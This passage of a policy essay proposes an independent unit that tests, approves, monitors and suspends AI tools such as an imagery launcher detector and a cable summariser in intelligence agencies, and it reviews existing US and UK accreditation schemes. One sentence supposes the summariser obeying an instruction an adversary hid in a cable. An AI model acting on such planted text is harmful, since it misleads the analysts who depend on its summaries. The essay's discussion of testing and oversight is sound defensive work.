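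The detector fails in snow, so the unit approves it only for images without snow. Under the rule about the whole interval, a detector that really found 84% of launchers would still fail about three times in four, because 200 images are too few to prove that it meets the standard. A developer who believes in a product therefore has a good reason to help the unit obtain more test images.

A senior official in the exercise run by Hughes and colleagues called authoritative statements of particular models' strengths and limitations essential. The unit's statement for the detector has to fit on one page, and analysts are more likely to read it if it is much shorter:

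> **Launcher detector, version 4.1. Tested September 2026.**
> Use it to choose which snow-free images of the northern region to open first. It finds about 83% to 92% of launchers there and raises about 600 false alarms per million tiles. Look at the image before you report an alert. It missed more than a third of the launchers in snowy images in our test, so search snowy images by hand. Do not use it to count launchers or to report that a site has none. We have not tested it on launchers under netting. This statement expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the software changes.

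To watch for drift, the unit adds 50 images of known launchers to the live stream each month. At a recall of 88%, the detector should miss about six. The unit suspends the detector if it misses 13 or more, which would happen by chance about once in 16 years of monthly checks if recall were still 88%. If recall fell to 65%, the check would have about a 93% chance of catching it in the first month. If recall fell only to 80%, the check would have about a one in five chance of catching it each month.

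Suppose the detector misses 15 launcher images in the January check. The unit suspends it that afternoon, and analysts go back to the list of priority sites. Testers find that 12 of the missed images came from one satellite, whose operator changed the file format in December. The alerts that analysts checked are still good, but the detector may have missed other launchers, so someone has to re-search the images collected since the December check, starting with the priority sites. The developers fix the file conversion, and the unit repeats the test on launcher images before restoring the detector.

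Testing the summariser takes more human work. Two readers who know the original language each read the cable before the summary, and a third settles their disagreements. They count an error as serious if it changes who did what, when or whether it happened, or if it adds a claim that isn't in the cable. The test uses 300 cables drawn at random and 150 that contain a warning of an attack. The unit writes some of the warning cables itself because real ones are rare. At 20 minutes per cable for each reader, the work takes 300 hours, or about two weeks for four people.

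The summariser rarely makes serious errors, but it may miss more than one warning in ten. The unit therefore allows analysts to use it on cables they would otherwise never read. Analysts must still open any cable they would have read without the summariser, even if the summary looks dull. The agency could add separate software that searches the original cables for warnings, and the unit would then test the two together.

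After approval, readers check 100 randomly chosen summaries each month, and seven or more serious errors lead to suspension. If the true rate of serious errors stayed at 2%, the check would lead to suspension in about one month in 250. If the rate rose to 10%, the check would lead to suspension within a month about 88% of the time.

One embarrassing summary isn't a reason to suspend the system, because a 2% error rate implies 200 bad summaries in every 10,000. An error of a kind that the test never covered is different, because the unit can't use the 2% rate to estimate how often it might happen again. If the summariser obeyed an instruction that an adversary had hidden in a document, for example, the unit should stop it at once.

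### What existing schemes can enforce

NGA has the closest thing to a working example of such a unit. In August 2024, it announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (GEOINT is intelligence from imagery and maps). Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said the United States might have to apologise for a mistaken identification, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). Whitworth reported that by May 2025 the agency had written criteria for a model card, a standard description of a model, and had accredited two models. Maven used one, and another intelligence agency had developed the other.

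Whitworth called accreditation an "open invitation", which suggests that developers could decline it. The incentive to accept seems to be financial. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a newer campaign in which companies can have their models validated in 90 days, and accredited firms may gain an advantage in competing for contracts. That could persuade a vendor to submit a model, but it gives nobody clear authority to withdraw one that has started to fail.

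The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has published frameworks that divide testing into four levels: the model, the larger system that contains it, the people who use it, and realistic operations. A validation unit could borrow this division, since a detector may pass on its own and still fail when analysts ignore it. The frameworks are guidance, but the Pentagon has firmer power over major weapons programmes, which by law can't go into full production until they have completed operational testing. That law is unlikely to cover an analytic tool that an agency buys by subscription.

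Banks have longer experience of independent review. American guidance from 2011 called for each of their models to be challenged by people who neither built it nor depended on it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it that April. According to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a brief summary, the new guidance still emphasises independent challenge and oversight of vendors.

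The guidance has little force by itself, however. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one regulator as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still step in when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law (KPMG, 2026). The guidance also excludes generative AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), so it would cover a bank's equivalent of the launcher detector but not of the summariser.

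The British design is still a proposal. Hughes and colleagues want a formal programme to accredit AI systems against minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and a record of bias. Testers inside each agency would then decide whether a system suits a specific problem, and the programme would accredit their testing process too. In April 2024, the British government had no formally agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems. The programme's strongest sanction would presumably be to withdraw an agency's accreditation, which would matter only if senior officials refused to rely on unaccredited systems.

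### What American policy requires

The June 2026 memorandum orders "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification across the national security agencies. It gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon (working through the NSA's director) 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods to two White House officials. The officials review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so the public may never see them. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if the money is available.

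The public text sets no pass marks and doesn't require testers to be independent of the programmes they test. Its strongest sanction is that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that AI should be reliable, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. This sanction is poorly suited to dealing with a specific technical fault, such as a model that fails in snow.

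In the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023, Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to issue guidelines for evaluating models, including conditions for monitoring them continuously and for retraining or retiring them. The retirement conditions are in effect a trigger for withdrawing a model, but Congress left the numerical thresholds to the director.

Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum favors speed or caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, makes a similar point more critically. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance than the administration took at first. The memorandum gives some support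 to both readings because it orders agencies to adopt the most advanced models rapidly and to test them rigorously, without stating which order takes priority when there isn't time for both.

### The case against slow approval

Ratcliffe said in his June speech that before he became director, the CIA took as long as 24 months to acquire a technology for the whole agency and at least nine more to assess its security. He said the process often took three years or more, by which time the technology was out of date. He wants most acquisitions to take no more than six months. Other agencies are under similar pressure. NGA's new Rapid Capabilities Office is meant to take more risk, according to Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026).

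Ratcliffe has a good point about delay, because a detector that waits a year for approval misses every launcher it would have found in that year. But his argument supports fast testing much better than it supports no testing. The delays he described came from procurement and security reviews, not from measuring error rates. He also promised to "experiment, and course correct as we go", and the CIA can't correct its course unless someone measures where a system is going wrong.

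The unit can save time by matching the test to the stakes. A check of 50 outputs might take two days and be enough for a tool that only changes the order in which analysts read material. Systems whose outputs analysts will cite need tests like the two above, which take weeks. If an output could lead to troops boarding a ship, the unit has to test the software and the staff together, and a commander who can't wait should act without the software.

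Even NGA's 90 days would be too long for every update to a model that changes each month, so it is important to compare versions on the same cases. Whitworth wanted accreditation to be "swift and repeatable", unlike the government's "onerous" process for authorising computer systems.

The unit may be limited more by staff than by time. Ratcliffe said that the CIA had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months. If one in ten were an AI system that took one person eight weeks to test, the unit would need about 12 full-time testers for initial tests alone. The CIA could probably find 12 people, but they would have to include imagery specialists and readers of rare languages, whom every other office also wants. Rotating analysts through the unit for a few months would help, and they would return to their regular jobs knowing how the tools fail.

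### Capture and secrecy

A validation unit may come under the control of the programmes it tests. NGA made Mark Munsell responsible both for recommending new AI projects and for governing AI, including through the accreditation pilot. He also ran the directorate for data and digital innovation at the same time. There is no evidence that this led to a bad accreditation, but an official who has promised results from a model has a reason to hope it passes. NGA has since created separate directors for AI programmes and AI standards, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). This will help only if the standards director can fail a model without damaging their own career.

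A validation unit needs a budget that doesn't come from the programmes it evaluates and a head who reports above them. It should tell legislators each year how many systems failed and how often someone overruled it. Legal independence offers only limited protection. The Pentagon's operational test office reports to Congress by law, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025.

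Secrecy makes testing harder because the best test images may come from a source so sensitive that the testers can't know about it. The unit can then write the scoring software and have cleared staff run it and return only the counts. It has to trust those staff to use the right images, so it should occasionally send someone with the necessary clearance to watch.

Vendors also keep secrets about how their models work, but the unit can measure a model's errors without knowing them. NGA already uses no-cost agreements to try out companies' products before it has a requirement for them. It can set one up in two weeks, and Whitworth counted 53 since 2018. The unit should run its tests on government computers, because questions sent to a vendor's servers would no longer be secret, and some would reveal what the agency is looking for.

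### One central unit or testers in every agency?

A central unit can apply the same pass marks across agencies, share scarce specialists and be more independent of the programmes. It also keeps five agencies from testing the same chatbot on the same task. But it will know less about each agency's work. A central tester may not realise that a particular desk depends on handwritten reports, or that its analysts use "launcher" to include the support truck. Testers inside the agency know these things and can see the classified data, but they work for the people who want the tool.

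The division Hughes and colleagues propose is sensible, but accrediting an agency's testing process doesn't prove that its tests are good, so the central unit should also retest some approved systems at random. If a fifth of an agency's approvals were wrong, properly retesting ten at random would expose at least one wrong approval about 90% of the time.

The central unit would then own the methods and the secret test sets for common tasks, such as translation from Russian. The data exchanges ordered by the June memorandum could help it collect the test sets. Agency testers would run the tests for each use and write the limits statements. They would also suspend a system on the day it failed, since a request to the central unit could take a week. They would need the central unit's agreement to restore the system, because colleagues are likely to press them hardest while it is switched off.
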